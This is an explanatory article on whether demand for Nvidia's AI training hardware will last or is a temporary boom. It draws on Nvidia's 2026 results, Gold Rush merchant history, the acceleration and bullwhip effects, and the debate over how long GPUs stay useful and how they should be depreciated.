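# Nvidia as a picks-and-shovels investment: is demand for AI training hardware durable or a temporary boom?

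## What is the picks-and-shovels argument for Nvidia?

Nvidia is an American company that designs most of the chips developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. It became known for its video game graphics cards, and games were still its largest business in the year to January 2022. By the autumn of 2026, data centres brought in 93% of its revenue, and it sold more than four times as much in one quarter as in the entire last year before the AI boom. Investors who favour the company often compare it to a merchant who sold picks and shovels in the California gold rush and made money whether or not the miners found gold. Sceptics answer that such a merchant has no income once the miners stop buying.

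### What Nvidia sells

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. A model is a very large table of numbers, and using it means multiplying those numbers by others and adding up the results, billions of times. An ordinary central processing unit (CPU) works through a few tasks at a time, each very fast. A graphics processing unit (GPU) does thousands of simple calculations at once. It was designed that way because a screen has millions of points to colour, and the colour of one rarely depends on its neighbours. AI arithmetic can also be split into many simple calculations that run at once. Research Affiliates, an investment firm, credits Nvidia with foresight for spending years on AI hardware and software before the market was large.

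Developers need the chips for both training and inference. Training is the computing that produces a model, including the experiments that precede the final run. The developer feeds the model examples, measures how far its output is from the correct one, adjusts every number in the table slightly to shrink the error, and repeats this for weeks or months. A single chip would need lifetimes to train a large model, so developers spread the work over tens of thousands of chips, which have to exchange results constantly. Inference is the computing used each time a finished model answers a request or carries out a task. The numbers in the table no longer change, but the chips have to do the multiplication again for every request.

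For Nvidia's prospects, training and inference differ mostly in who decides how much hardware to buy. Developers choose how much training to do and pay for it before the model earns anything, while demand for inference depends on how much people use the model. Nvidia does not report revenue from the two separately (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*), so any figure for "training demand" is an outsider's estimate.

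Nvidia's product has grown from a chip into something closer to a whole computer room. Its newest system in late 2026, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a complete rack, a tall cabinet that holds 72 GPUs, Nvidia's own CPUs and the links between them. Nvidia also sells the networking gear that connects racks, and it supplies CUDA, the software programmers use to run code on its GPUs. In the quarter to April 2026, it sold $60.4 billion of computing equipment and $14.8 billion of networking to data centres (Nvidia, 2026). Networking sales had tripled in a year, while computing sales rose 77%. Nvidia's chips for game consoles, PCs, cars and robots are now in a small division called Edge Computing.

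### Who buys it

Hyperscalers are the few companies that run the largest data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta. AI clouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are newer companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. Model developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train their own large models, often on rented chips. Some ordinary companies also want AI computing on their own premises, and some governments want it in their own countries. In the summer of 2026 Nvidia (2026) announced a national AI computing project with Japan's government, and a similar build-out in South Korea with SK Telecom, Naver and the investor Brookfield.

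Nvidia sorts all of these into two groups when it reports data centre sales. "Hyperscale" covers the public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies, and "AI Clouds, Industrial and Enterprise" covers everyone else. In the quarter to October 2026, sales were $60.1 billion to the first group and $47.5 billion to the second, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a machine-written summary of Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator. Sales to the second group had nearly tripled in a year. Growth rates in the same filing imply that sales to hyperscalers had risen by about 70%.

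The labels are based on who paid Nvidia, which is often not the company that needed the computing. Anthropic, for example, gets much of its Nvidia capacity through cloud providers. The results announcement reprinted in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* lists an expansion of that access among the quarter's highlights. Nvidia books such a sale under the cloud company's group, though the demand comes from a model developer. Google fits several labels because it is a hyperscaler, develops its own models, and designs the TPU, a custom chip that does the same work as Nvidia's.

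### How large the business has become

Nvidia's financial year ends in late January, so its fiscal 2027 is roughly calendar 2026. In the third quarter of fiscal 2027, which ended on 25 October 2026, revenue was $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier. Analysts had forecast $109.1 billion on average, according to *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026). Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of revenue, and net income was $65.3 billion. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the product, was about 75%, though Nvidia expects 71–72% in the following quarter. The shares rose more than 4% on the evening of the results, after a week-long slide set off by the abrupt resignation of the chief executive, Jensen Huang.

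Fiscal 2023, which ended on 29 January 2023, was the last year before the boom. The two columns below compare that full year with the quarter to October 2026.

| | Fiscal 2023 (12 months) | Quarter to 25 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $27.0 billion | $115.8 billion |
| Data centre revenue | $15.0 billion | $107.6 billion |
| Data centre share of revenue | 56% | 93% |
| Operating income | $4.2 billion | $77.5 billion |
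| Net income | $4.4 billion | $65.3 billion |
| Gross margin | 56.9% | 74.8% |

The comparison slightly overstates the boom, because fiscal 2023 was a bad year. Nvidia (2023) reported flat revenue and a 55% fall in net income, with gaming sales down 27%. But comparing with a good year makes little difference. In fiscal 2022, Nvidia earned $9.8 billion, less than a sixth of what it earned in the October 2026 quarter alone.

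Nvidia's full-year data centre sales overtook its gaming sales in fiscal 2023. Data centre sales rose 41% to $15.01 billion, while gaming sales fell to $9.07 billion, according to Guru3D's copy of the results. HotHardware noted at the time, in *NVIDIA Shares Surge As AI Powerhouse Rakes In Billions*, that gaming had been the top earner a year before. The change was due partly to the slump in gaming and partly to data centre growth that began well before the AI boom. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that set off the boom, in November 2022, with only two months of Nvidia's financial year left.

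Nvidia's revenue then rose from $60.9 billion in fiscal 2024 to $130.5 billion in 2025 and $215.9 billion in 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Nvidia reported data centre sales of $62.3 billion for the quarter to January 2026, and these grew to $75.2 billion, $89.0 billion and $107.6 billion in the next three quarters. In November 2026 its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, raised the growth forecast for the year to January 2028 from 70% to 75%, as Wheatley reported. If Nvidia meets that forecast and its forecast of $130 billion for the quarter to January 2027, its sales in the year to January 2028 would be roughly $740 billion.

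### The argument for the shovel seller

Jim Kelleher, an analyst at Argus Research, made Nvidia his top pick among chip companies as the "key supplier of 'picks and shovels' in the generative AI gold rush". Neil Shah, in *Edison explains*, traces the idea to California, where merchants who sold tools "often earned more reliably than the prospectors". Spelled out, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Many firms are competing to build and sell AI.
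2. Nobody can tell in advance which of them will win.
3. All of them need the same tool, and Nvidia makes it.
4. Nvidia gets its money when it delivers the tool, before anyone knows whether the buyer will profit from it.
5. So an investor who believes in AI, but cannot pick the winner, does better to own Nvidia than to own any one of the competitors.

Many firms are competing, and the competition has broadened. In Nvidia's August 2026 results, Huang said that a single AI lab had been driving the build-out a year earlier and that several were now expanding in parallel. He has an interest in saying so, but the growth in sales outside the hyperscalers fits his account. It is also fair to say that nobody can name the winner, because the lead in AI models has changed often.

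The premise that everyone needs Nvidia's tool is much weaker. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, and Amazon has a custom chip, Trainium, although Huang described Nvidia's platform in a May 2026 company announcement as the only one that "powers every frontier and open source model". Most developers want what Nvidia sells, but some of the largest can get by with less of it, unlike miners, who all needed shovels.

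Nvidia also has to wait for some of its money after delivery. At the end of July 2026, customers owed it $63.1 billion for goods already supplied, about two months' sales. That delay is ordinary for a company selling to other companies, and it doesn't undermine the picks-and-shovels premise, because a developer whose model fails in the spring has still paid for the chips it trained on in the autumn. But that payment doesn't guarantee that the developer will order more.

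### The argument against

Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the crash of 2008, uses the same metaphor to reach the opposite conclusion. In November 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported, he compared Nvidia to Cisco, whose networking equipment carried the early internet and whose shares fell more than 80% after the dot-com bubble burst. Cisco too stood at the centre of a boom "with the picks and shovels for all". Six months later Burry (2026), in *The Heretic’s Guide to AI’s Stars Part III*, conceded that demand for Nvidia's products was strong, but argued that it came from a concentrated set of buyers, distorted by "a training and benchmarking phase that will not last". The steps are these:

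1. Nvidia's revenue is its customers' capital expenditure, that is, their spending on assets that last several years. Nobody wants an AI chip for its own sake. Economists use the term derived demand for demand of this sort, which exists only because people want what the tool makes.
2. A small number of customers do much of the spending, so a few budget decisions can move Nvidia's sales.
3. Customers will enlarge their yearly spending only while they expect more computing to repay its cost. When it no longer does, they have reached saturation.
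4. Since they build similar products for similar markets, they may well reach it at about the same time.
5. So Nvidia is exposed to the fortunes of the whole AI industry, and owning it does not spread that risk.

Both arguments can be sound at once, because selling to every AI developer protects a chip seller against the failure of one of them but not against a fall in total demand. Suppose five developers each spend $20 billion a year on chips. One fails, and the other four take over its customers and its need for computing. The seller still takes in about $100 billion, while an investor who had backed only the failed developer loses everything. Suppose instead that all five survive, but each decides it has enough computing and halves its order. The seller's revenue drops to $50 billion, regardless of which developer was winning.

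The case against also depends on the buyers being few and changing their spending together, and Nvidia disputes that they are few. Kress told analysts in August 2026 that customers other than hyperscalers would make up roughly half of the data centre business. Estrada (2026), in *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business*, took this as evidence that Nvidia no longer depends on four or five large technology budgets. Half is a generous rounding, since the share was 45% in the quarter Kress was reporting on and 44% in the next, when sales to hyperscalers grew faster than the rest. That is still a large share, and several years of hyperscaler budget cuts would hurt Nvidia less than they would have in 2024 or 2025.

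The other buyers may not be independent of the AI boom. Kress also said that venture capital funds had put more than $400 billion into AI companies in the first half of 2026, and that about 70% of such money is spent on computing. Estrada reports that she offered this as proof of broad demand. But it also means that many of the newer customers pay with investors' money, and investors could stop funding them all at once. Government programmes and carmakers' own data centres are a better hedge, but Nvidia does not publish how much each group spends.

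### Durable market or temporary boom

Disputes about Nvidia often stall because one side argues that AI will matter and the other that sales cannot double every year, and both are right. AI hardware is a durable market if yearly spending on AI chips stays near its present level or above once the first build-up ends. It is a temporary boom if yearly spending falls far below its peak and takes years to recover. A plateau therefore counts as durable. Steep drops that reverse within a year or so, of which the chip industry has had many, fit neither definition.

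At the pace of the October 2026 quarter, Nvidia alone sells about $430 billion of data centre equipment a year. Calling the market durable means predicting that buyers will keep spending at least that much every year after the rush to build the first generation of AI data centres ends.

Even a correct answer to that would leave two questions open. Demand may last but go elsewhere, if the hyperscalers shift their work to custom chips or a rival undercuts Nvidia's prices. Nvidia may also keep its customers while its shareholders do badly. If today's share price already assumes years of rapid growth, a market that lasts but levels off will disappoint them. Shah calls the picks-and-shovels trade "no longer a fresh idea", and an argument that every investor has heard is probably reflected in the price. When Nvidia's shares cost 110 times yearly earnings, Research Affiliates agreed that the company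 was "for now" the shovel maker for AI and thought its long-term prospects were terrific, but still warned that the share price might be a bubble.

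## Did the sellers of shovels get rich in real gold rushes?

People who went to California during the Gold Rush but didn't mine did better, on average, than the miners, so the picks-and-shovels story is partly true. But the prices of merchants' goods collapsed in 1851, while the number of miners was still rising, and by 1860 nearly half of San Francisco's first importers had left the city.

### Miners and everyone else

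James Marshall found gold at John Sutter's mill in January 1848. President Polk confirmed the rumours that December, and 80,000 to 90,000 migrants a year followed in 1849 and 1850 (Margo, 2000, *Wages in California during the Gold Rush*). By the end of 1850, at least 1.9% of native-born American men aged 20 to 40 were in California. *Gold Rush Legacy* (Clay and Wright, 2012) puts the true share nearer 3.1%, because the census missed people and some counties' returns have not survived.

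*Migrating to Riches?* (Clay and Jones, 2008) combines new data from the censuses of 1850 and 1852 with an existing public sample of the 1850 census to examine who joined the gold rush and how they fared. The economic gains were generally small or even zero for miners but large for nonminers.

The nonminers included carpenters, clerks, wagon drivers and lawyers as well as merchants, and the data end in 1852, before the worst of the merchants' bankruptcies. This is therefore not proof that shopkeepers did better than miners.

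High wages probably explain part of the nonminers' advantage. Margo used US Army payrolls for civilians hired at its Californian posts to estimate that a common labourer's pay rose from $1.00 a day in 1847 to $7.17 in 1849. A skilled artisan earned about $12 a day that year. These workers shared in the boom without owning inventory that could lose its value, so their high pay is stronger evidence against mining than for selling shovels.

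Mining paid badly because almost anyone could take it up. Congress let people take gold from public land for free. The miners wrote their own rules, most of which required a man to keep working his claim or lose it. Clay and Wright argue that these rules managed turnover more than they kept newcomers out. Each new arrival therefore competed for a limited amount of easy gold. Storekeeping was also open to newcomers. Margo notes that many migrants saw the profit in carrying goods to the mines and set up shop in tents.

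### Samuel Brannan's shortage

Samuel Brannan, the usual example of the rich shovel seller, started with a great advantage. He owned a store at Sutter's Fort, published a San Francisco newspaper and heard about the gold early. Before telling anyone else, he bought up all the equipment and provisions in northern California that a prospector might need, according to *The Irish-American who became the first millionaire west of the Mississippi* in The Irish Times. He then reportedly walked through San Francisco waving a vial of gold flakes and shouting the news. By June 1848, 4,000 to 5,000 miners were at work.

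Brannan's rivals could not restock quickly, since a ship from the East Coast took three to eight months to sail around Cape Horn. For a season he had a near-monopoly on supplies. FoundSF's *Samuel Brannan*, a page in an online archive of San Francisco history, describes him as the first millionaire of the California gold rush, though he never mined.

Brannan's later poverty, which sceptics like to mention, had little to do with selling shovels. He died poor in a boarding house in Escondido in 1889. FoundSF attributes his decline to falling land values, drinking, gambling and an expensive divorce. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, to which he once belonged, likewise lists bad investments and an 1870 settlement that gave his wife half of the estate. His career shows that a monopoly on supplies could make a man very rich in 1848, but it is much weaker evidence about the merchants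 who arrived later and had no monopoly.

### From shortage to glut

For a while the latecomers did well too. In 1849 an egg cost $1 and a pair of boots $100, according to an 1855 chronicle of the city reprinted in FoundSF's *Monetary Crisis 1850 and Oversupply Crisis of 1851*. At one point small iron tacks sold for their weight in gold, because builders used them to fasten muslin to wooden partitions and the country had hardly any.

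Merchants in Boston or Chile who heard of such prices had good reason to send a cargo, but they couldn't know how many others were doing the same. News could cross Panama in weeks, but bulky goods went round Cape Horn, so the prices that had prompted a shipment were months old when it arrived. Senkewicz (1979), in *The Inflation of an Overdone Business*, describes shippers sending whatever they could and hoping for the best. Their goods arrived together, and auctioneers sold whole shiploads for very little. By the spring of 1850 people were using chests of tobacco as paving and house foundations.

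Even local importers could not foresee a glut. On 30 July 1853 the San Francisco firm of Grogan and Lent told a supplier in Chile that flour was selling for at least $18 and would reach $24, and asked for more "quickly". Two weeks later Alexander Grogan wrote to the same supplier that business was very dull, and blamed overstocking.

Margo's estimates show how quickly the merchants' prices fell, alongside the wages of people who sold only their labour:

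| Year | Wholesale prices (1860 = 100) | Labourer's daily wage | Artisan's daily wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1849 | 166 | $7.17 | $12.01 |
| 1850 | 167 | $4.20 | $6.42 |
| 1851 | 100 | $3.48 | $6.18 |
| 1852 | 131 | $3.32 | $5.06 |
| 1853 | 107 | $3.00 | $4.99 |
| 1854 | 101 | $2.59 | $4.85 |
| 1855 | 117 | $2.40 | $4.70 |

Wholesale prices in California fell by 40% between 1850 and 1851, even though merchants were gaining customers. The state's population nearly tripled between 1850 and 1852, from 93,000 to about 264,000. According to Clay and Wright, gold output and the number of miners did not peak until 1852. Prices fell because the supply of goods grew faster than the number of customers. They recovered in 1852, when eastern suppliers held back shipments, and dropped again when shipments resumed.

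The index is rough and covers a limited range of goods. The complaints Senkewicz quotes are about flour, barley and lumber, with hardly any mention of shovels. But shovels came to California on the same ships, and rivals were free to send more.

Importers tried to restore the shortage by agreeing to hold goods back. One group pushed up the price of coffee in January 1854 and lost control of it in less than a month. Similar schemes for flour failed in 1853, 1855 and 1856. The weaker firms needed cash to send to their suppliers on the steamer that left for the East every two weeks, so somebody always sold. One newspaper estimated that a third to a half of the dealers could not afford to wait.

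In 1856 the importers led a force of 6,000 vigilantes that took over the city and hanged four men. Senkewicz suspects they hoped, among other things, to frighten off new shipments and so raise the value of the stock in their warehouses. His evidence is circumstantial, and other historians emphasise public order or the merchants' wish to recover their social standing.

The damage is hard to measure, but bankruptcies rose from 77 in 1854 to 197 in 1855, with liabilities of more than $8 million, according to PCGS's *The History of United States Coinage As Illustrated by the Garrett Collection*. A lawyer wrote in February 1855 that only lawyers were doing well. The glut was not the only cause of the bankruptcies, because a run on the banks that month brought down several large ones.

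Senkewicz takes the figure for importers who had left by 1860 from a doctoral thesis by Peter Decker, who also wrote *Fortunes and Failures* (1978), a history of the careers of San Francisco's merchants and other white-collar workers. Some of those importers may have left because they had made their fortunes and wanted to go home, so the figure is not a failure rate.

Risk also varied within the trade. According to the chronicle on FoundSF, the heaviest losses in 1850 and 1851 fell on shippers outside San Francisco, because most of the city's firms sold other people's goods on commission. When prices fell, a commission agent lost some income, but the cargo's owner could lose most of what he had paid for it.

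### Levi Strauss and the sellers who lasted

Levi Strauss's business did last. He was a dry goods wholesaler, not a tailor, and he arrived in San Francisco in 1853, according to Levi Strauss & Co.'s own historian in *The Truth — and Exaggerations — of LS&Co* (Panek, 2024). By then mining had already peaked and the market was filling up again. He had learned the trade from his half-brothers, who ran a wholesale business in New York. The popular story that he arrived in 1850 with a roll of canvas and made it into trousers for the miners is wrong.

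The riveted trousers came almost twenty years later. Jacob Davis, a tailor in Reno, Nevada, was already using rivets on horse blankets, and he tried them on a pair of work trousers that a woman ordered for her husband. Davis was a customer of Strauss's firm, and in 1872 he wrote to propose a joint patent, which the government granted on 20 May 1873. Some miners wore the trousers, but Strauss built his business by selling general goods in the years after the rush and then acquired a product that rivals could not legally copy.

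Some makers of mining equipment also did well and outlasted the rush, partly because they stopped depending on gold. As the easy gold ran out, mining companies turned to washing down hillsides with jets of water and crushing rock from underground, which took far more machinery than panning. San Francisco workshops began making leather hoses for the mines in 1857 and soon sold them to fire departments around the world. Others made pumps, drills and steam engines. The Nevada silver rush, which began in 1859, brought more mining customers, but by then the toolmakers could also sell to other industries. Clay and Wright report that the 1870 census recorded 42 steam engines in California's mines and 604 in its manufacturing firms.

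Trade looks profitable if the examples are all people who got rich. American Heritage cites Darius Ogden Mills, who came with the first wave in 1849, never panned for gold and died very rich. Investors rarely hear about the firms that went bankrupt in 1855. The saying that the way to profit from a gold rush is to sell shovels also has a doubtful origin. Investors often attribute it to Mark Twain, but usually without naming a book or letter in which he wrote it, and Twain didn't go west until 1861.

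### When selling tools pays

In California, sellers of supplies did much better than the miners when supplies were scarce and rivals could not quickly bring more. Brannan had that advantage in 1848 because the nearest large source of goods was months away. The flour importers of 1853 could charge high prices only until the next fleet arrived. A longer-lasting barrier, such as Strauss's patent, could protect a seller even after goods became plentiful.

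So far Nvidia resembles Brannan more than the flour importers. Its gross margin of about 75% shows that it is not selling into a glut. Margins that high also give rivals a strong reason to enter the market, as the price of boots did in 1849, so Nvidia's prospects depend on how well its software and its lead in design keep them out.

A seller also needs a continuing supply of customers. Clay and Jones's result implies that most of the people buying shovels gained little or nothing from using them. Sales could continue because new miners kept arriving with their savings. Clay and Wright note that total arrivals were as much as 50% larger than California's recorded population in 1852, which suggests that many people had tried mining and left. A tool seller can therefore prosper for some years on customers who, as a group, make no money. To keep prospering after newcomers stop arriving, it has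 to find other buyers, as the makers of pumps and hoses did.

The comparison with Nvidia is weakest when it comes to buyers. California had roughly 58,000 miners in 1850, going by Margo's figures. They often paid in gold dust, which merchants weighed on their own scales, according to a case study from the University of Oxford. No miner bought enough to demand a discount or to justify setting up his own shovel factory, and one miner giving up hardly affected a merchant's sales. California's gold output declined gradually from 1852 to 1865, so merchants had years to look for other business.

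A few hyperscalers, by contrast, buy more than half of Nvidia's data centre products. They can bargain over price, and if several of them cut their budgets together, Nvidia's sales would fall within a quarter or two. The Gold Rush had no equivalent, since the merchants of the 1850s suffered from too many rivals while their customers were still digging. A closer precedent is the collapse of the telecom equipment suppliers after 2000, when their customers all stopped buying at once.

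## Why do sales of tools swing more than the work they are used for?

A toolmaker's sales can fall while its customers are doing more work than ever. Tools last for years, so customers buy new ones either to replace old ones or to do more work than before. As soon as the work stops growing, they buy only replacements.

A shoe factory with ten machines that each last ten years normally replaces one a year. If shoe sales rise by 10%, it needs an eleventh machine and buys two that year, so the machine maker's sales double. If shoe sales then hold steady, the factory goes back to buying about one a year, and the machine maker's sales fall by half even though shoe sales have not fallen. *The Accelerator and Say's Law* (Mises Daily, 1956), an essay critical of the theory behind this example, has a table with the same result.

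Demand for the machines, like demand for Nvidia's chips, derives from demand for what they are used to make. J. M. Clark's *Business Acceleration and the Law of Demand* (1917) described how changes in demand for a finished product cause larger and more sudden changes in demand for the equipment that makes it. Economists call this the acceleration effect. Sales of long-lived equipment depend on how fast its users are growing, so sales can fall when that growth slows.

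The effect is strongest when users have no idle equipment and cannot get more work out of what they own. AI companies met the first condition in early 2026. *The Great GPU Shortage* (SemiAnalysis, 2026) reports that every type of GPU available for rent on demand was sold out. They don't fully meet the second, since better software lets the same chip answer more requests.

### The arithmetic for AI chips

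The shoe factory's purchases follow a simple formula, which works for AI chips too:

yearly purchases = (growth rate + 1/useful life) × installed base

The installed base is all the AI chips in use at the start of the year, measured here by their computing power. The growth rate is the percentage by which buyers expand this base during the year. Useful life is the number of years a chip earns more than it costs to run. If chips have a useful life of five years, buyers retire a fifth of the base each year.

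Suppose buyers have 100 units of computing in use and replace a fifth of them each year. If the amount in use grows by 60%, they buy 60 units to expand and 20 as replacements, or 80 in all. They start the next year with 160. If growth then slows to 20%, they buy 32 to expand and 32 as replacements, or 64 in all. Chip sales fall by a fifth even though the amount of computing in use grows by a fifth. If growth stops, they buy only the 32 replacements. For sales to stay at 80, the amount in use has to grow by 30%.

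A shorter useful life makes the drop smaller. The table repeats the example for chips that last three years, so buyers retire a third of the base each year.

| Growth of the installed base | Purchases, five-year life | Purchases, three-year life |
|---|---|---|
| First year: 60% | 80 | 93 |
| Second year: 60% | 128 | 149 |
| Second year: 30% | 80 | 101 |
| Second year: 20% | 64 | 85 |
| Second year: 0% | 32 | 53 |

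When growth slows to 20%, sales of the three-year chip fall by 9% instead of 20%. When growth stops, they fall by 43% instead of 60%. Nvidia's sales would therefore be steadier if its chips went out of date quickly, but its customers would have to buy 53 a year instead of 32 to maintain a base of 160.

### Most chips are too young to replace

The formula overstates replacement demand for Nvidia's chips because it sets retirements at a fifth of the base every year. That rate would be right if the base held equal numbers of new and old chips. In a market that has been growing fast, most chips are young and few are due for retirement.

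Suppose the installed base of chips has grown by 60% a year for a long time, and every chip leaves service after exactly five years. In the year the base grows from 100 to 160 chips, customers buy 66, only 6 of them to replace old ones. If growth then stops, purchases fall by 85% to 10 the next year. They rise to 16, 26 and 41 as larger batches of chips reach the end of their five years, and return to 66 only in the fifth year. Sales would have gone through a temporary boom even though customers never used less computing than at the peak.

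Replacement still appears to be a small part of the hyperscalers' spending, judging by their accounts. *AI支出热潮是否正在埋下“贬值定时炸弹”？*, an article by 李 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta were on course for about $750 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, against yearly depreciation of about $116 billion. Depreciation is the part of the cost of earlier purchases that a company charges against this year's profit. It only roughly approximates replacement spending, because it includes buildings and because much of the equipment it covers is years from retirement. But if these companies had spent only as much as their depreciation, their capital expenditure would have been about 85% lower.

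### Cheaper computing

The example so far is in units of computing power, but Nvidia's shareholders care about dollars, and each dollar buys more computing every year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, estimates that computing power per dollar spent on AI chips has risen by about 49% a year since 2023, with a plausible range of 36% to 66%. At 49%, a given amount of computing costs about a third less each year.

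In the example with five-year chips, growth of 20% in the second year would then bring in 43 rather than 64, measured in first-year prices. With no growth, revenue would be about 21, roughly a quarter of the first year's 80. To keep revenue flat, the base would have to grow by about 55% rather than 30%.

Replacement demand shrinks most because the chips being replaced are the oldest and cost the most for their computing power. At Epoch AI's rate, matching the computing power of a five-year-old chip costs about 14% of what the old chip cost, and matching that of a three-year-old chip costs about 30%. The recovery to 66 in the earlier example would amount to only about 9 in spending.

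A customer replacing old chips may spend far more than it would take to match their computing power. If it fills the same building with the newest chips, at a similar total price, it ends up with several times the computing it had before. It will do so only if it has a use for the extra computing. A model developer may have to upgrade because its rivals have, even if its old chips work perfectly. Rajgopal (2026) makes the related point in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that the spending a company needs just to hold its position can exceed its depreciation.

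Even flat spending, which would count as a durable market, is therefore harder to sustain than it sounds. Buyers who spend the same sum every year get 49% more computing each year, and their installed base eventually grows at nearly that rate too. Someone has to find uses for all that computing. Lower prices do create new uses, because tasks that were too expensive to give to a model become worth doing. But for Nvidia's sales to hold up, those uses have to grow about as fast as prices fall.

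According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Nvidia could easily absorb that slowdown. But if growth slowed again, to 1.5-fold, total spending on AI chips would stop growing, even though buyers would still be adding 50% more computing power than they did the year before.

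The 49% figure is only a rough guide. Epoch AI uses each chip's theoretical top speed and the price of the chip without the server around it. There was also almost no gain until the middle of 2024, then a near-doubling once buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's generation of chips from 2024 and 2025. Nvidia has some control over the price, too. While customers are queuing, it can charge more for a new chip and keep more of the value of each improvement, which slows the fall in prices and supports its revenue.

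### Orders placed in a shortage

The acceleration effect would operate even if every buyer ordered exactly what it needed, but in a shortage buyers often order more. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, studied the bullwhip effect, in which orders vary more than sales to final customers, and the variation grows at each step back towards the first supplier. A manufacturer that sees only incoming orders can badly misjudge final demand. According to the paper, the market for memory chips is often said to be much more volatile than the market for the computers that contain them.

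Rationing is one cause of these swings. Suppose four companies need 50 chips each, but the supplier has only 100 and shares them out in proportion to orders. A company that asks for 50 will get 25. If it asks for 100 while the others ask for 50, it will get 40, so every company has a reason to exaggerate. If all four ask for 100, each gets 25 again, but the supplier now has orders for 400 chips when the companies need only 200. When production catches up, each company takes its 50 and cancels the rest. Orders halve although the underlying need hasn't changed, and a supplier that enlarged its factory to make 400 chips has twice the capacity it needs.

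The other causes are ordering in large batches, price changes that lead customers to stock up early, and forecasting. A company whose sales jump may take this as the start of a trend and order extra stock on top of replacing what it sold. Its supplier then sees an even bigger jump and does the same. The problem is hard to cure because it can happen even when every company in the chain acts sensibly.

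SemiAnalysis found that in early 2026, renters with on-demand GPUs kept them despite higher prices, and some sublet parts of their clusters. AI clouds rushed to buy hardware before prices rose, which worsened the shortage and raised prices further. Anjney Midha, founder of the investment firm AMP, has said that there is a bubble in wasted GPUs rather than in AI.

None of this shows how many of Nvidia's orders are padding. When a warehouse supplying 73 grocery shops in China ran low, the shops rushed to stock up, but this accounted for only about a tenth of the extra variation in orders. AI customers also have a reason not to over-order that the buyers in the rationing example lack. SemiAnalysis reports that some developers were paying more than 20% in advance on contracts of four years or longer, and few companies would do that for computing they planned to cancel. A likelier risk is that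 they take delivery of chips they won't need for a year or two. Nvidia would be paid for those chips but would sell fewer later.

### How many years does a chip last?

A chip's useful life affects both how soon Nvidia's customers need a replacement and the profits they report, and the public argument has mostly been about the profits. A company that buys a chip spreads the cost over the years it expects to use it. In Rajgopal's example, a $40,000 chip costs $10,000 a year over four years but $5,000 a year over eight. The same chip therefore makes the company look more profitable if it chooses eight years.

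Hyperscalers used to spread the cost of servers over three or four years and now use five or six, according to *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026). In early 2025, Amazon shortened this period from six years to five for some of its equipment, citing the pace of change in AI, while Meta lengthened it to five and a half years for most of its servers. Amazon's change added $1.4 billion to its 2025 depreciation, and Meta's reduced its depreciation by $2.92 billion, according to figures from Hudson Labs. Amazon also took a charge of about $920 million for equipment it had decided to retire early.

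Michael Burry attacked the longer depreciation lives in November 2025, calling the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He estimated that the big technology companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He reasoned that Nvidia brings out new chips so quickly that the old ones are worth using for only two or three years (Usvyatsky, 2025, *Depreciation of GPUs*). Nvidia replied in a memo to Wall Street analysts that its customers choose lives of four to six years because that is how long they see the chips staying in use, and that A100 chips from 2020 were still running at high utilisation. The National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025) covers the exchange.

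The word "fraud" is the weakest part of Burry's case. Useful life, Usvyatsky explains, is an estimate that managers make and auditors review, and under accounting rules companies are expected to revise it as they learn more. When Amazon and Google lengthened their estimates between 2022 and 2024, many of their data centres still held mostly ordinary CPU servers. Usvyatsky thinks the better criticism is that companies didn't revisit their estimates once GPUs filled the racks, and she expects those using six years for GPUs to shorten them, as Amazon did. Cooper is less concerned, arguing that companies with different replacement plans can honestly choose different useful lives, and that a company that picks too long a life will later have to explain a loss to its shareholders.

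Burry's claim about economics is harder to dismiss. Chris Brightman, an investment manager quoted by Fortune (2026), also argues that the chips' real lives are much shorter than five or six years. He counts an asset as obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its running costs, its depreciation and the cost of the money tied up in it. That is a sensible test of whether a chip was a good purchase, but it doesn't predict when the owner will replace it, which is what Nvidia's replacement sales depend on. The purchase price is already spent, so an owner keeps a disappointing chip running as long as it brings in more than its electricity and upkeep cost, unless a newer chip could make much better use of the same space and power.

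Wear will rarely force owners to replace their hardware. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, looked at 1,056 A100 and H100 chips in an American academic supercomputer and found that the operators had physically replaced six, or less than 1% a year for either model. Google's cloud business shut down its last P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after that model's launch, and Microsoft's retired the V100 eight years after its launch. Those figures overstate the life of a typical chip, since cloud companies keep buying a model for some time after it launches. Zeoli also argues that a GPU earns most of its money in its early years.

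In the argument over how long AI chips stay useful, each side's position partly conflicts with its own interests. Nvidia says its chips have long useful lives, which reassures customers and their lenders but means fewer replacement sales. Burry, who has bet against Nvidia's shares, says the chips' useful lives are short, which would hurt Nvidia's customers but give Nvidia steadier business if they could afford to keep buying.

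### What older chips rent for

The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, and some customers renewed old contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier. Many in the industry had expected the H100's rent to fall once Blackwell arrived. If Burry's estimate of two to three years were right, the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, should have been close to worthless by 2026.

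In the 12 months to November 2026, the H100 rental index from the data firm Silicon Data rose nearly 60%, to about $3.11 an hour. CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, told investors that its prices for the A100 and H100 generations had risen 30–50% in a single quarter. Both figures come from *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026), a summary of a Yahoo Finance report in the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報. The summary adds that H100 rents were still below their September 2024 level.

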